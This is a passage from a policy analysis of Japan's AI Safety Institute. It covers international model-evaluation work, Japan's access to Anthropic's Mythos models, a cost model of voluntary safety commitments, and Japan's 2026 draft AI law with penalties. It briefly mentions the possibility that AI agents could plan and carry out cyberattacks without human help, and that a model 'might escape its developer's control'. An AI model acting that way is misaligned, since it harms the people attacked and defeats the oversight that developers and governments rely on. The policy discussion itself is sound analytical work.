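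The Network released the evaluation reports on both exercises at its meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. In February 2026 its members published a document on where they agree and disagree about evaluating AI. One point of agreement that J-AISI highlighted is that evaluators should be clear about the purpose of a test. The purpose affects almost every choice in the test. For example, testing whether a bank can safely use a chatbot requires typical customers' questions, while testing whether a model could help terrorists requires experts who try hard to make it do so.

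J-AISI took part in both exercises, announced the language report with Singapore and has shown its own evaluation tool to the other members. It has also continued to join a red-teaming competition in Singapore and invited Japanese security companies to take part in January 2026. J-AISI reports that this work has brought better methods and closer contacts, but it doesn't mention any developer repairing a model or postponing a release because of a joint test. The participants designed the exercises to improve methods, so this isn't a failure on their own terms, but it limits how much the exercises can help correct risky practices.

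### Bilateral work with the United States and the United Kingdom

J-AISI's best-defined work with an American body is a comparison of guidance documents. In 2024 it and NIST produced what they call a crosswalk between Japan's AI Guidelines for Business and NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks, beginning with the terms each uses. A Japanese company that already follows the ministries' guidelines can use it to see which parts of the American framework it has covered, and an American company can do the reverse. J-AISI has since worked on a standard procedure for making crosswalks, so that other institutes can compare their guides and test data in the same way.

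This saves companies money and may help them sell AI abroad. It does little to help oversee frontier models, because two governments can use the same terms for a risk without knowing whether a particular model poses it.

J-AISI lists exchanges of views with the British institute, as it does with institutes and governments from the European Commission to Malta. Britain has gone further with some other countries. In May 2026 its technology ministry, DSIT (2026), announced a pact with Australia on fast-moving AI security risks. J-AISI has noticed that members of the Network are exploring such bilateral technical cooperation. Japan would gain much from an arrangement with the British institute, which has six or seven times J-AISI's staff and has tested frontier models.

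In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised to work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by ARY News. Kendall said many countries wanted to learn from the British institute's work. Much of this interest came from its test that month of a new Anthropic model. The government planned to publish its best practice on evaluating models at the institutes' July meeting.

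### Whether Japan could get access to Claude Mythos

The model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled in April 2026 but didn't release to the public because its ability to find software flaws could help attackers. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to about 50 companies and organisations, including American technology giants, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems first. The British institute tested Mythos that month and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses.

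Japan was not in the first group. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government opened negotiations with Anthropic (VOI's *Japan Seeks Access to Anthropic AI*, citing Kyodo). But the decisive conversation seems to have been between the US and Japanese finance ministries. On 12 May the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, that Japan's government and companies would get access within two weeks (Jiji Press's *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026)). Three days later an Anthropic executive, Michael Sellitto, met a senior member of the ruling party in Tokyo and said the company hoped to cooperate fully with Japan's measures against cyberattacks (Adnkronos' *Anthropic Executive Vows to Cooperate with Japan on Mythos* (2026)).

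Without waiting for access, the Japanese government published Project YATA-Shield, a package of measures against AI-assisted cyberattacks, on 18 May. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起* summarises the package for hospitals and other organisations. The government asks operators of important infrastructure to repair known flaws quickly and prepare for incidents, and software makers to use powerful AI to find flaws before they release a product. "Technical support by J-AISI" appears among the measures without further detail.

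On 2 June, Anthropic gave Mythos access to about 150 more companies and organisations in more than 15 countries, including the Japanese government and several Japanese financial institutions (Jiji Press (2026), *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*). Katayama explained the arrangement that evening, and the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026) shows how little of it Japan controlled. The Japanese and US governments had coordinated the timing of the announcement. The financial institutions had their own contracts with Anthropic, so Katayama would not name them. The Japanese government had paid nothing. She regarded the access as a deal between private parties, although she acknowledged that the government was leading the process. She also suggested that the Americans had needed to settle difficult questions about classified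 information and defence.

Katayama did not mention J-AISI. The National Cybersecurity Office was to work with companies to fix the flaws, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026), and the government did not disclose whether any company outside finance had access. Japan counts 15 industries as critical infrastructure, including electricity and water.

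Japan had therefore obtained a model that the general public couldn't use, a real achievement for a country with no legal claim to it. But it obtained Mythos to defend Japanese systems. A bank can use Mythos to find weaknesses in its own software, but an evaluator would want to know what an attacker could do with the model, whether its safeguards hold and whether the developer should release it. The published terms gave no Japanese body a role in answering those questions, whereas the British institute had tested the model weeks earlier.

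The access was also less secure than it looked. On 9 June Anthropic released two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either, citing national security, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. In *米国政府はなぜ最先端 AI を停止させたのか*, an analysis for the Daiwa Institute of Research, Nitta and Tanabe (2026) attribute the order to a fear within the Trump administration that AI was nearing the point where it directly affects national security.

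It is unclear whether the order ended Japan's use of the earlier Mythos Preview. When asked about this on 16 June, Katayama said a suspension would not necessarily be a major issue yet, because Japan was still setting up the environment for its tests. The South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported that by late June the US government was letting Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms again.

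Japan also had a second supplier, OpenAI, which had already given it access to GPT-5.5, a model that Katayama described as said to have similar abilities. In late June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI updated its cybersecurity model and expanded its partnerships with organisations in Japan and several other countries. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) notes that the updated model scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software flaws, slightly above the 83.8% for Mythos 5, and that it was unclear why the US government treated the two companies differently. Dealing with several developers protects Japan if it loses access to one of them, but offers less protection against a decision in Washington that covers them all.

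### Shared methods, some shared findings, separate decisions

The institutes have made the most progress on methods. Japanese evaluators can now use translated test questions, advice on checking AI graders, and lessons about testing agents. J-AISI could hardly have produced these alone with 30 people. Cooperation on methods is easy to agree on because nobody has to reveal secrets or give up powers.

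Findings also reach other countries, often through publication. The YATA-Shield package drew on British and American warnings, and the government's advice to infrastructure operators cited the British evaluation of Mythos Preview on the importance of regular updates, strict access controls and good records. Hospitals and power companies in Japan received better advice because an institute in London had tested an American model. This is probably the clearest practical benefit Japan has had from another government's evaluation of a frontier model.

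Relying on British testing has limits. Katayama pointed out that Japanese financial institutions run a relatively large share of their systems on their own premises, so a foreign test may not cover the weaknesses that matter most to them. Japan could also stop receiving British findings, which depend on developers' cooperation. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly left the British institute out of its pre-release testing for the first time, for its Mythos 5.1 model (Kelly 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). After reports that the White House had restricted British access, Britain's AI minister said the country would keep its early access to the latest models (Japan Today, *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*).

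The episode is a reason not to expect too much from a bigger J-AISI. The British institute has the staff and reputation that Japan's ruling party wants for its own, yet it still had to reassure the public that it could see new models. More staff would still help Japan, because developers have little reason to share a model with people who can't test it properly. J-AISI could also do much more testing of models already on the market.

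National governments still make the decisions. The US government stopped foreigners from using Mythos 5 without any visible role for the Network, and its allies had to find out afterwards what had happened. On 16 June, four days after the order, Katayama said Japan had "not yet received a precise and official explanation". Japanese officials were exchanging views on the matter at the G7 summit, already under way in Evian, France, and she expected the summit to discuss it the next day. She did not ask for a vote on what the United States restricts, and said that if Washington controlled the information, it would be enough for Japan to be treated as well as the most favoured country.

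Katayama's main worry was whether the three days when people worldwide could use the new models had increased the danger to Japan's financial system. J-AISI's planned evaluation environment might one day help answer such a question. In June 2026, according to the Financial Services Agency's transcript, she was still waiting for an assessment from the United States and preparing for the worst case.

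## Whether voluntary rules hold when developers compete

Anthropic could reportedly leave the British institute out of its testing of Mythos 5.1 because their arrangement was voluntary. A developer can likewise withdraw from any voluntary safeguard, and competition may give it a reason to do so.

### A small model of the developer's choice

Suppose a developer gives outside testers a month with every new model before releasing it. If the company cares only about money, it will keep this safeguard when

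C ≤ R + pS

C is the profit a company loses by keeping a safeguard. R is what the company would lose in reputation and business by dropping the safeguard. S is the sanction for dropping it and p is the chance of being caught, so pS is the expected sanction.

Under soft law S is zero, so the condition becomes C ≤ R. Voluntary rules can therefore work if reputation matters enough. Yoshinaga's account of Japanese business implies that R is large in Japan. R could also be large for frontier developers if responsible practices help them recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Amodei has an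 obvious interest in saying this, but it is plausible because the industry competes hard for a small number of specialists.

The cost of keeping a voluntary commitment (C) depends on what rivals do. If every developer spends a month on outside testing, customers can't get a new model sooner from a competitor, and the company mostly earns the same money later. If rivals stop testing, they release first and some customers switch to them. The reputational damage from breaking the commitment (R) may fall at the same time, because a company attracts less criticism for abandoning a practice that nobody else follows.

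The table shows two markets in which R is $200 million and there is no sanction. The figures are invented, except for the $417 million, which is calculated later.

| Market | C if rivals keep the safeguard | C if rivals drop it | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | $100 million | $417 million | Copies its rivals |
| Prisoner's dilemma | $300 million | $417 million | Drops the safeguard whatever its rivals do |

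In an assurance game, each developer prefers to be safe as long as the others are. Shared guidelines can be enough, because developers need only a common standard and some confidence that the others follow it. If q is the chance that rivals keep the safeguard, the developer's expected loss from keeping it is 100q + 417(1 − q) million dollars, which falls below $200 million once q passes about 68%. Honest public reports and outside audits could give developers this confidence without penalties, which is the best theoretical argument for something like the Hiroshima reporting framework.

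In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains $100 million by dropping the safeguard even if it is certain its rivals will keep it. All the developers may be worse off when everyone drops it, and all may sincerely want a common rule, but each has a reason to break the rule once it exists. To remove that reason, someone has to add at least $100 million to the expected cost of breaking the rule.

Developers in the same market can face an assurance game over one safeguard and a prisoner's dilemma over another. A developer loses few customers by refusing to explain how to make nerve gas, but it could lose many by holding back its best model for three months.

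### What a fine would change

The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, or about $4.17 billion a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). If keeping a safeguard cost OpenAI 10% of one month's sales, it would lose about $417 million.

The next table shows how much reputation would have to be worth for OpenAI to keep the safeguard under different sanctions. Amounts are converted at ¥150 to the dollar. The last row assumes Japan accounts for 3% of OpenAI's revenue, a figure chosen only to illustrate the scale.

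| Sanction | Chance of being caught | Expected sanction | Reputation loss needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | $0 | $417 million |
| Fine of ¥100 million | 100% | $0.67 million | About $416 million |
| Fine of ¥100 million | 50% | $0.33 million | Almost $417 million |
| A year's exclusion from Japan | 50% | $750 million | None |

The fine makes almost no difference because, even if OpenAI were certain to pay it, dropping the safeguard would save the company more than 600 times as much. At the rate of loss in this example, OpenAI would lose as much as the fine in about 70 minutes.

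The lost profit would be smaller than the lost sales, because a company that serves fewer customers spends less on computing power. If these savings offset half of OpenAI's lost revenue, C would be about $208 million, still more than 300 times the fine. But customers who leave for a month may never return, which would make C larger.

Unlike fines, orders reduce what a developer gains by dropping the safeguard. If officials found out after a week and made OpenAI restore it, the company would have saved about $96 million and would then have to bear the rest of the cost. The order would also end the danger, whereas a fine might leave the unsafe model on sale. But if the only consequence of defying the order is a single fine of ¥100 million, the company can pay it and carry on without the safeguard.

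Disclosure raises both p and R. Customers can't punish a company for dropping a test they never knew about. The businesses that did not cooperate with Japan's Article 16 inquiries lost little or no reputation, because the government did not name them.

Exclusion from the Japanese market is the largest threat in the table, but also the hardest to carry out. It would cut Japan's own banks and hospitals off from a tool they use, and a developer might doubt that any minister would do it. The government spent the spring of 2026 negotiating for access to Claude Mythos and would find it awkward to shut out its developer. A shorter exclusion would be more believable, but on the assumptions above it would have to last more than three months to outweigh $417 million, even if OpenAI were certain to be caught.

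Even a small fine may be useful if it officially establishes a violation. A bank or government department might refuse to renew a contract with a supplier that an authority had found to have broken the law, and losing the contract could cost the supplier far more than the fine.

The model omits several factors. Managers may care about preventing a catastrophe for its own sake, and engineers may resign if a company abandons its principles. Developers also compete again with every release, so one that drops a safeguard may lose out if its rivals respond by doing the same. Nobody can measure R precisely. Most importantly, the formula omits harm to the public, so a safeguard that protects millions of people can fail the test, and a useless one can pass if customers like it.

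### What companies did with their public commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more joined over the following year. They promised, among other things, to red-team their models, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence of meeting them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, took the first six places, so the companies closest to the frontier did better than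 the others.

The 16 companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero. The model would predict this, because strong security is expensive and customers can't see it. But a company could score zero without neglecting security. Companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret, and Wang and colleagues gave a zero wherever they found no public evidence. Some of the companies also barely develop AI models. It is clearer that the White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, so the public had to rely on whatever the companies chose to publish. Even a high score doesn't show that a company changed its behaviour because of its promise.

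The commitments that companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 were more demanding. Twenty companies each agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how they would identify and control severe risks. They also promised to decide in advance which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those limits. By November 2025, eight of the twenty had not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). This is a poor record, because writing a framework costs a large company very little, and less than keeping the other commitments would.

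*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the frameworks that twelve companies had published by then against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard is severe for such a young industry, but a company that adopted the best existing practice among its peers on each criterion would score 54%, so the companies could promise much more than they do. None of the twelve committed to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and many used phrases such as "may consider" when describing pauses in development.

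These grades measure written promises, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework requires. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for outside reviewers because it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. Anthropic has agreed to commission such a review about once a year, but the reviewer will check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe.

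### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Several developers have rewritten their policies so that their own safeguards may depend on what competitors do.

Under the "marginal risk" section of its *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for a capability if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this and conclude that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support that claim.

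Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust" its requirements. OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, states the conditions immediately after that sentence, so the sentence alone makes the policy look looser than it is. The policy also has some logic, because OpenAI's refusal prevents less harm if a terrorist can already get the same help from a rival's model. That reasoning is much weaker for a model that might escape its developer's control, because a second uncontrolled model adds to the danger of the first.

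The conditions limit a race to the bottom but do not rule it out. Two companies that both followed this clause could not drive each other's safeguards down, since neither could go below the other. But a careless third company could lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own level. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it had met the conditions. The clause permits OpenAI to lower its safeguards, but is not evidence that it has done so.

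According to Stelling and colleagues, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify a release on the grounds that its model adds little to the risk competitors already pose, which the previous version did not allow. They also found that xAI promised in February 2025 to have outsiders test its safeguards, but had dropped the promise by August. Neither company clearly explained why. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company can weaken its public wording while its internal practice stays the same or improves.

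In February 2026, Anthropic made the most important change. It had previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and to pause if it could not. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current text, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone because of a "collective action problem", in which developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one developer paused while others went ahead. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

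An appendix describes two situations in which Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if necessary. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. It would then match or exceed their precautions.

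This company policy is close to an assurance game. Anthropic promises to wait when C is low, either because no rival can take its customers or because its rivals are being careful too. The second promise applies only if Anthropic is confident that all of its competitors are being careful, so one secretive developer is enough to release Anthropic from it. The company also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but it does not commit to doing so.

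An Anthropic executive explained the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers believe the company broke its word. The research organisation GovAI also reacted rather negatively at first, but its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* stresses that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

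Anthropic (2026) credits its old policy with pushing the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025 at what it calls a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. But Anthropic often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds, and it feared it could not provide the safeguards for later models alone. It kept its promise while the safeguards were affordable, but withdrew it before the most expensive ones were required. This is an argument against relying on voluntary commitments, even sincere ones, for the models that will need the costliest precautions.

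### Developers that held back anyway

Developers can choose caution even when they face competition. Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from the public in April 2026, although no law required it to and the restriction presumably reduced its sales.

The circumstances made this restraint easier, though. Anthropic had one of the few models with such abilities, so the public could not switch to an equivalent, and the restriction brought the company prestige and contacts with governments. Two months later, it released successors to the public. That delay is a useful head start for a bank with software to repair, but the episode doesn't show that Anthropic would have waited a year while a rival sold a similar model openly.

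The Chinese developer Moonshot voluntarily accepted a lower score on a hacking test by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The removal reduced the score from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The benefit to the public is less clear, because the previous model had scored 33%, so attackers still gained a far better tool. Moonshot also published the weights in November, so others can retrain the model on the missing material. The omission did not obviously hurt Moonshot commercially. In early December its model still led the open-weight models on an independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

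Anthropic has since delayed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). He added that no incident had prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the company also waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research that would make future models more capable.

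Delaying training by several weeks puts a developer at a real disadvantage in a close race, so Anthropic's delay is evidence that developers sometimes slow down voluntarily. But Anthropic took these steps while its chief executive was campaigning for a law and an incoming Congress was preparing to write one, and it could reverse them at any time.

### What two older industries show about the threat of law

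After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the public came to distrust chemical companies everywhere. In 1989 the American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety codes for its members. Nash found that trade associations impose such codes only in industries that citizens and governments see as unsafe or untrustworthy, a description that now fits frontier AI fairly well.

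*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) is the best-known test of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies and found no sign that members had reduced their pollution faster. If anything, they had improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions, because some companies will benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work it requires.

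A later paper, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004), discusses three versions of this problem. A company can free-ride by staying outside the programme and still benefiting when the industry's reputation recovers. The worst polluters may be the most eager to join, since they most need protection from criticism. And a company that has joined may take less care because the public now assumes it is careful. All three could affect a reporting scheme that awards a logo without checking companies' answers.

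The industry replied that the research described an older programme. By 2002 it had replaced its codes with a new management system and added compulsory security measures that outsiders had to verify, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Voluntary programmes can therefore improve, as this one did by adding compulsory rules. Lenox told the newspaper that the whole industry had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programmes discipline their members through campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

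The Voluntary Action Plan on climate change, which the Japanese business federation Keidanren launched in 1997, is a more encouraging example. Each industry set its own target, and together they aimed to keep carbon dioxide emissions from industry and energy production in 2010 at or below the 1990 level. Keidanren reported that the participating industries beat this goal on average between 2008 and 2012. The financial crisis had helped by reducing production, and industries that choose their own targets can choose easy ones. Even so, few voluntary plans anywhere have set a measurable national goal that companies then met.

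The plan had advantages that AI guidelines lack. Companies could count their emissions in tonnes, and government committees reviewed each industry's figures every year. Nearly all the companies were Japanese and would go on dealing with the same ministries for decades. They also wanted to avoid a carbon tax and compulsory emissions trading. Keidanren opposed both, and good results gave it an argument against them. The argument worked for a long time, and parliament did not pass a law making emissions trading compulsory for the largest emitters until 2025.

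The threat of legislation can thus act as a penalty, but each company bears only part of the expected cost that its misconduct creates for the industry. Suppose a new law would cost each of five developers $1 billion, and one developer's misconduct would make that law five percentage points more likely. The expected cost to the five together is $250 million, but the developer that misbehaves bears only $50 million of it, which would not be enough to change its decision in the earlier prisoner's dilemma example. The threat works better where a trade association can punish the offender on everyone's behalf, as Keidanren's members might expect it to, but no association has that power over OpenAI, Google and xAI.

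### Developers who ask for binding rules

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed the idea within nine hours. On 29 September they signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

If the developers meant what they said, the frontier may be an assurance game, in which each would slow down if the others did. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also endorse a general slowdown, hoping that its rivals would slow down while it did not. Public statements therefore can't show which game the developers are in. A request for enforceable rules is better evidence of an assurance game, because a developer that planned to cheat would have less reason to want inspections.

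Amodei made such a request on 30 November. He accepts that responsible companies can lead others to improve by example, but argues that this is not enough, since "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. This claim is stronger than the model's result. Even if most developers kept every safeguard, one that did not could still release an AI model that helped someone build a biological weapon.

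He proposed that American legislation follow five principles, which Stanton sets out in detail:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could block a release, or even training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
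- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.
- A waiting period would apply before a much more capable model could help build its successors. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give its length as 60 to 90 days.
- The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

In the model, the evaluators would raise p, and the power to block a release would make S far larger than a modest fine would. The waiting period and the limit on pace would keep C down because they would hold rivals back as well. Amodei's proposal is therefore a reasonable answer to the problem he describes, though it would also help his own company by slowing its competitors.

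David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators are fixed costs. If complying costs $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.04% of it on compliance, while a startup with $50 million would spend 40%. Sacks also says the system would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

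Sacks had already objected in October to a bill that Anthropic had drafted and was circulating in Congress. The bill treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, a threshold that Sacks said would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). But he said some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. The EU and California already use different thresholds, so the dispute is partly about where to set a threshold that lawmakers can change.

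Other critics thought the bill would have required too little of Anthropic. It would reportedly have let the government act against a model only when a catastrophe, such as a major cyberattack or a biological weapon, was imminent. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports complaints that this would let technology companies decide how many deaths were acceptable. A company trying to capture its regulator might well want a law that covers many competitors but seldom lets the government intervene. The November principles are harder to explain as regulatory capture because they would let officials block Anthropic's training runs, though the public outline is much less precise than a bill.

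Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf would not leave the industry to police itself, but he objects to giving Amodei so much influence over how to deal with the race. A legislature can meet this objection by taking evidence from people with no stake in the industry.

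The charge of regulatory capture fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. Fixed compliance costs favour large companies. But a waiting period for much more capable models would affect the leader first and give the others time to catch up, so Anthropic would lose some of its lead. Lawmakers could remove most of the burden on startups by applying the duties only above a high threshold of computing power or revenue. The duties would then not cover smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards, a gap that VandeHei and Allen say has long worried safety advocates.

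## Why Japan moved towards binding duties in 2026

In about four and a half months, the Japanese government went from a general promise to review its AI law to the outline of a bill with penalties. Its officials were drafting duties for AI developers while Amodei and his critics argued about what the US government should require of some of the same companies.

### From a promise of review to a bill

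The cabinet made the promise in the second AI Basic Plan, which it adopted on 14 July 2026. In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office raised the concern, which it still treated as a possibility, that AI agents might find a flaw in a computer system, then plan, carry out and adjust an attack without human help. It proposed "responsible agile governance", which combines legal measures such as the AI Promotion Act with technical controls and better management inside organisations. According to MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026), the cabinet also wanted a larger role for J-AISI.

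The plan, as quoted by One Asia Lawyers, includes a "proactive and constant" review of the AI Promotion Act. The firm told clients in August that the present law was an interim step. But the promise of a review does not commit Japan to adding penalties.

In October the Cabinet Office set up a working group of seven under its AI strategy panel. George Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs it. The other six members are Ikegai and another professor, two lawyers, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren. According to 日本時事新聞, the Cabinet Office explained that people were increasingly worried about highly capable AI putting lives in serious danger, through misuse or unexpected behaviour.

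The group first met on 28 October. Akihisa Shiozaki, state minister at the Cabinet Office, told it that a simple choice between stricter and looser regulation was no longer enough. On 11 November officials presented a draft with four parts: a duty to keep AI safe, reports to the state, a power to recommend measures, and a power to issue orders backed by penalties. A fuller outline followed on 18 November, and members considered it by circulating papers instead of meeting. The government panel outlined the bill on 27 November.

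On 9 November, Prime Minister Takaichi told an international conference on AI security, hosted by France, that Japan would review the AI law and related systems. Six companies gave evidence two days later, at the meeting where officials presented their draft. The companies could therefore influence the details of the bill more easily than the decision to prepare one.

The government wants to finalise the bill early and submit it to the Diet, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*. No submission had been reported by 5 December. In *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, Faisal (2026) expects the government to submit it during the ordinary session that opens in January 2027. If the bill moved at the same pace as the AI Promotion Act, the duties would begin in the autumn of 2027.

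### Which providers and which dangers

The working group wanted new duties for three kinds of danger: cyberattacks that use AI; terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons; and unexpected AI behaviour that seriously disrupts society. It thought these dangers had become much more prominent since the AI Promotion Act passed. It rejected a single law for all AI risks, and other problems would stay under existing laws and guidelines. Those problems presumably include the sexualised images and copied characters that brought X and ByteDance into conflict with the government earlier in the year.

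Officials explained the scope by dividing AI into systems above and below a certain level of performance, and risks into specified risks and all others. Under this division, only specified risks from high-performance AI would need hard law.

The duties would apply to a provider only if its AI were capable enough to play a central part in causing serious harm and people in Japan used it to a certain extent. The group was considering exempting services whose specialised design makes them low-risk. The bill would not penalise users, according to a Kyodo report relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

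Where the law already ensures that a model is safe, the group also advised caution about giving companies that build the model into their products the same duties as its provider. If a Japanese bank adds a frontier model to its chatbot, for example, the provider is better placed than the bank to make the model refuse dangerous requests.

It had not decided how capable a model must be for the law to apply. Foreign legislators have used the amount of computation that goes into a model, but one member expected that amount to fall and wanted to measure abilities as well. Measuring abilities would fit the dangers better, since attackers care about what a model can do, not how much computation went into it. But somebody would have to test a model before anyone knew whether the law applied to it. Another member warned that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether they were covered.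 A list of named providers would remove that uncertainty, and Faisal reports that the government would designate providers by their number of users and the performance of their products.

### From a safety duty to a penalty

The table combines the 18 November outline, as 日本時事新聞 describes it, with Kyodo's account of the bill.

| Step | What would happen | What the published accounts leave open |
|---|---|---|
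| Safety duty | The provider takes measures, such as making its AI refuse questions about cyberattack methods and biological weapons, and stopping it from breaking into other companies' servers | How effective the measures have to be, and whether the duty begins before release |
| Incident report | The provider tells the government about serious harm | What counts as serious, and how soon the report is due |
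| Demand for information | Officials require answers from the provider | How they will protect trade secrets |
| Recommendation | Officials who find the measures inadequate ask for improvements | How long the provider has to respond |
| Order | Officials require the improvements if the provider ignores the recommendation | Whether they can skip the recommendation in an emergency |
| Penalty | The state punishes a breach of an order or of the reporting duty | The type and size of the penalty |

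The group called this an indirect penalty because the company is penalised for ignoring an official demand or order, not for the unsafe conduct. In one passage, it described penalties for companies that do not follow a recommendation. But its list of what the law should contain attached them to orders and reporting duties, and Jiji and Kyodo also describe penalties for disobeying orders. The group most likely meant that ignoring a recommendation leads to an order, and ignoring the order leads to a penalty.

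Indirect penalties answer one of the main objections the government's advisers raised in 2025, that a law with penalties has to define exactly what it forbids. Under the new approach, parliament could require "measures to ensure safety" in general terms. Officials would then tell a particular company which safeguard to repair, so the company would know what it had to do to avoid punishment. This is quite close to agile governance, since the statute sets the goal and officials set the means in orders they can change.

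The disadvantage is that a company can neglect its safeguards until someone notices. Suppose a developer releases a model with weak protection against misuse, and attackers use it to break into a power company. The developer has to report the harm, and officials recommend a repair. If the developer makes the repair then, or waits until it is ordered to and obeys, it faces no penalty for the earlier neglect. At the group's first meeting, a member raised the possibility of direct penalties and emergency orders where public safety was at stake. The group decided against direct penalties, and emergency orders are not on its list of powers.

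The bill would help most with collecting information. Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act refers to harm that has already happened, but the group wanted officials to be able to collect information quickly when serious harm had occurred or might occur. It called this "indispensable" for deciding what the government itself should do. Even if the developer refused to change its model, officials who understood the attack could warn other power companies.

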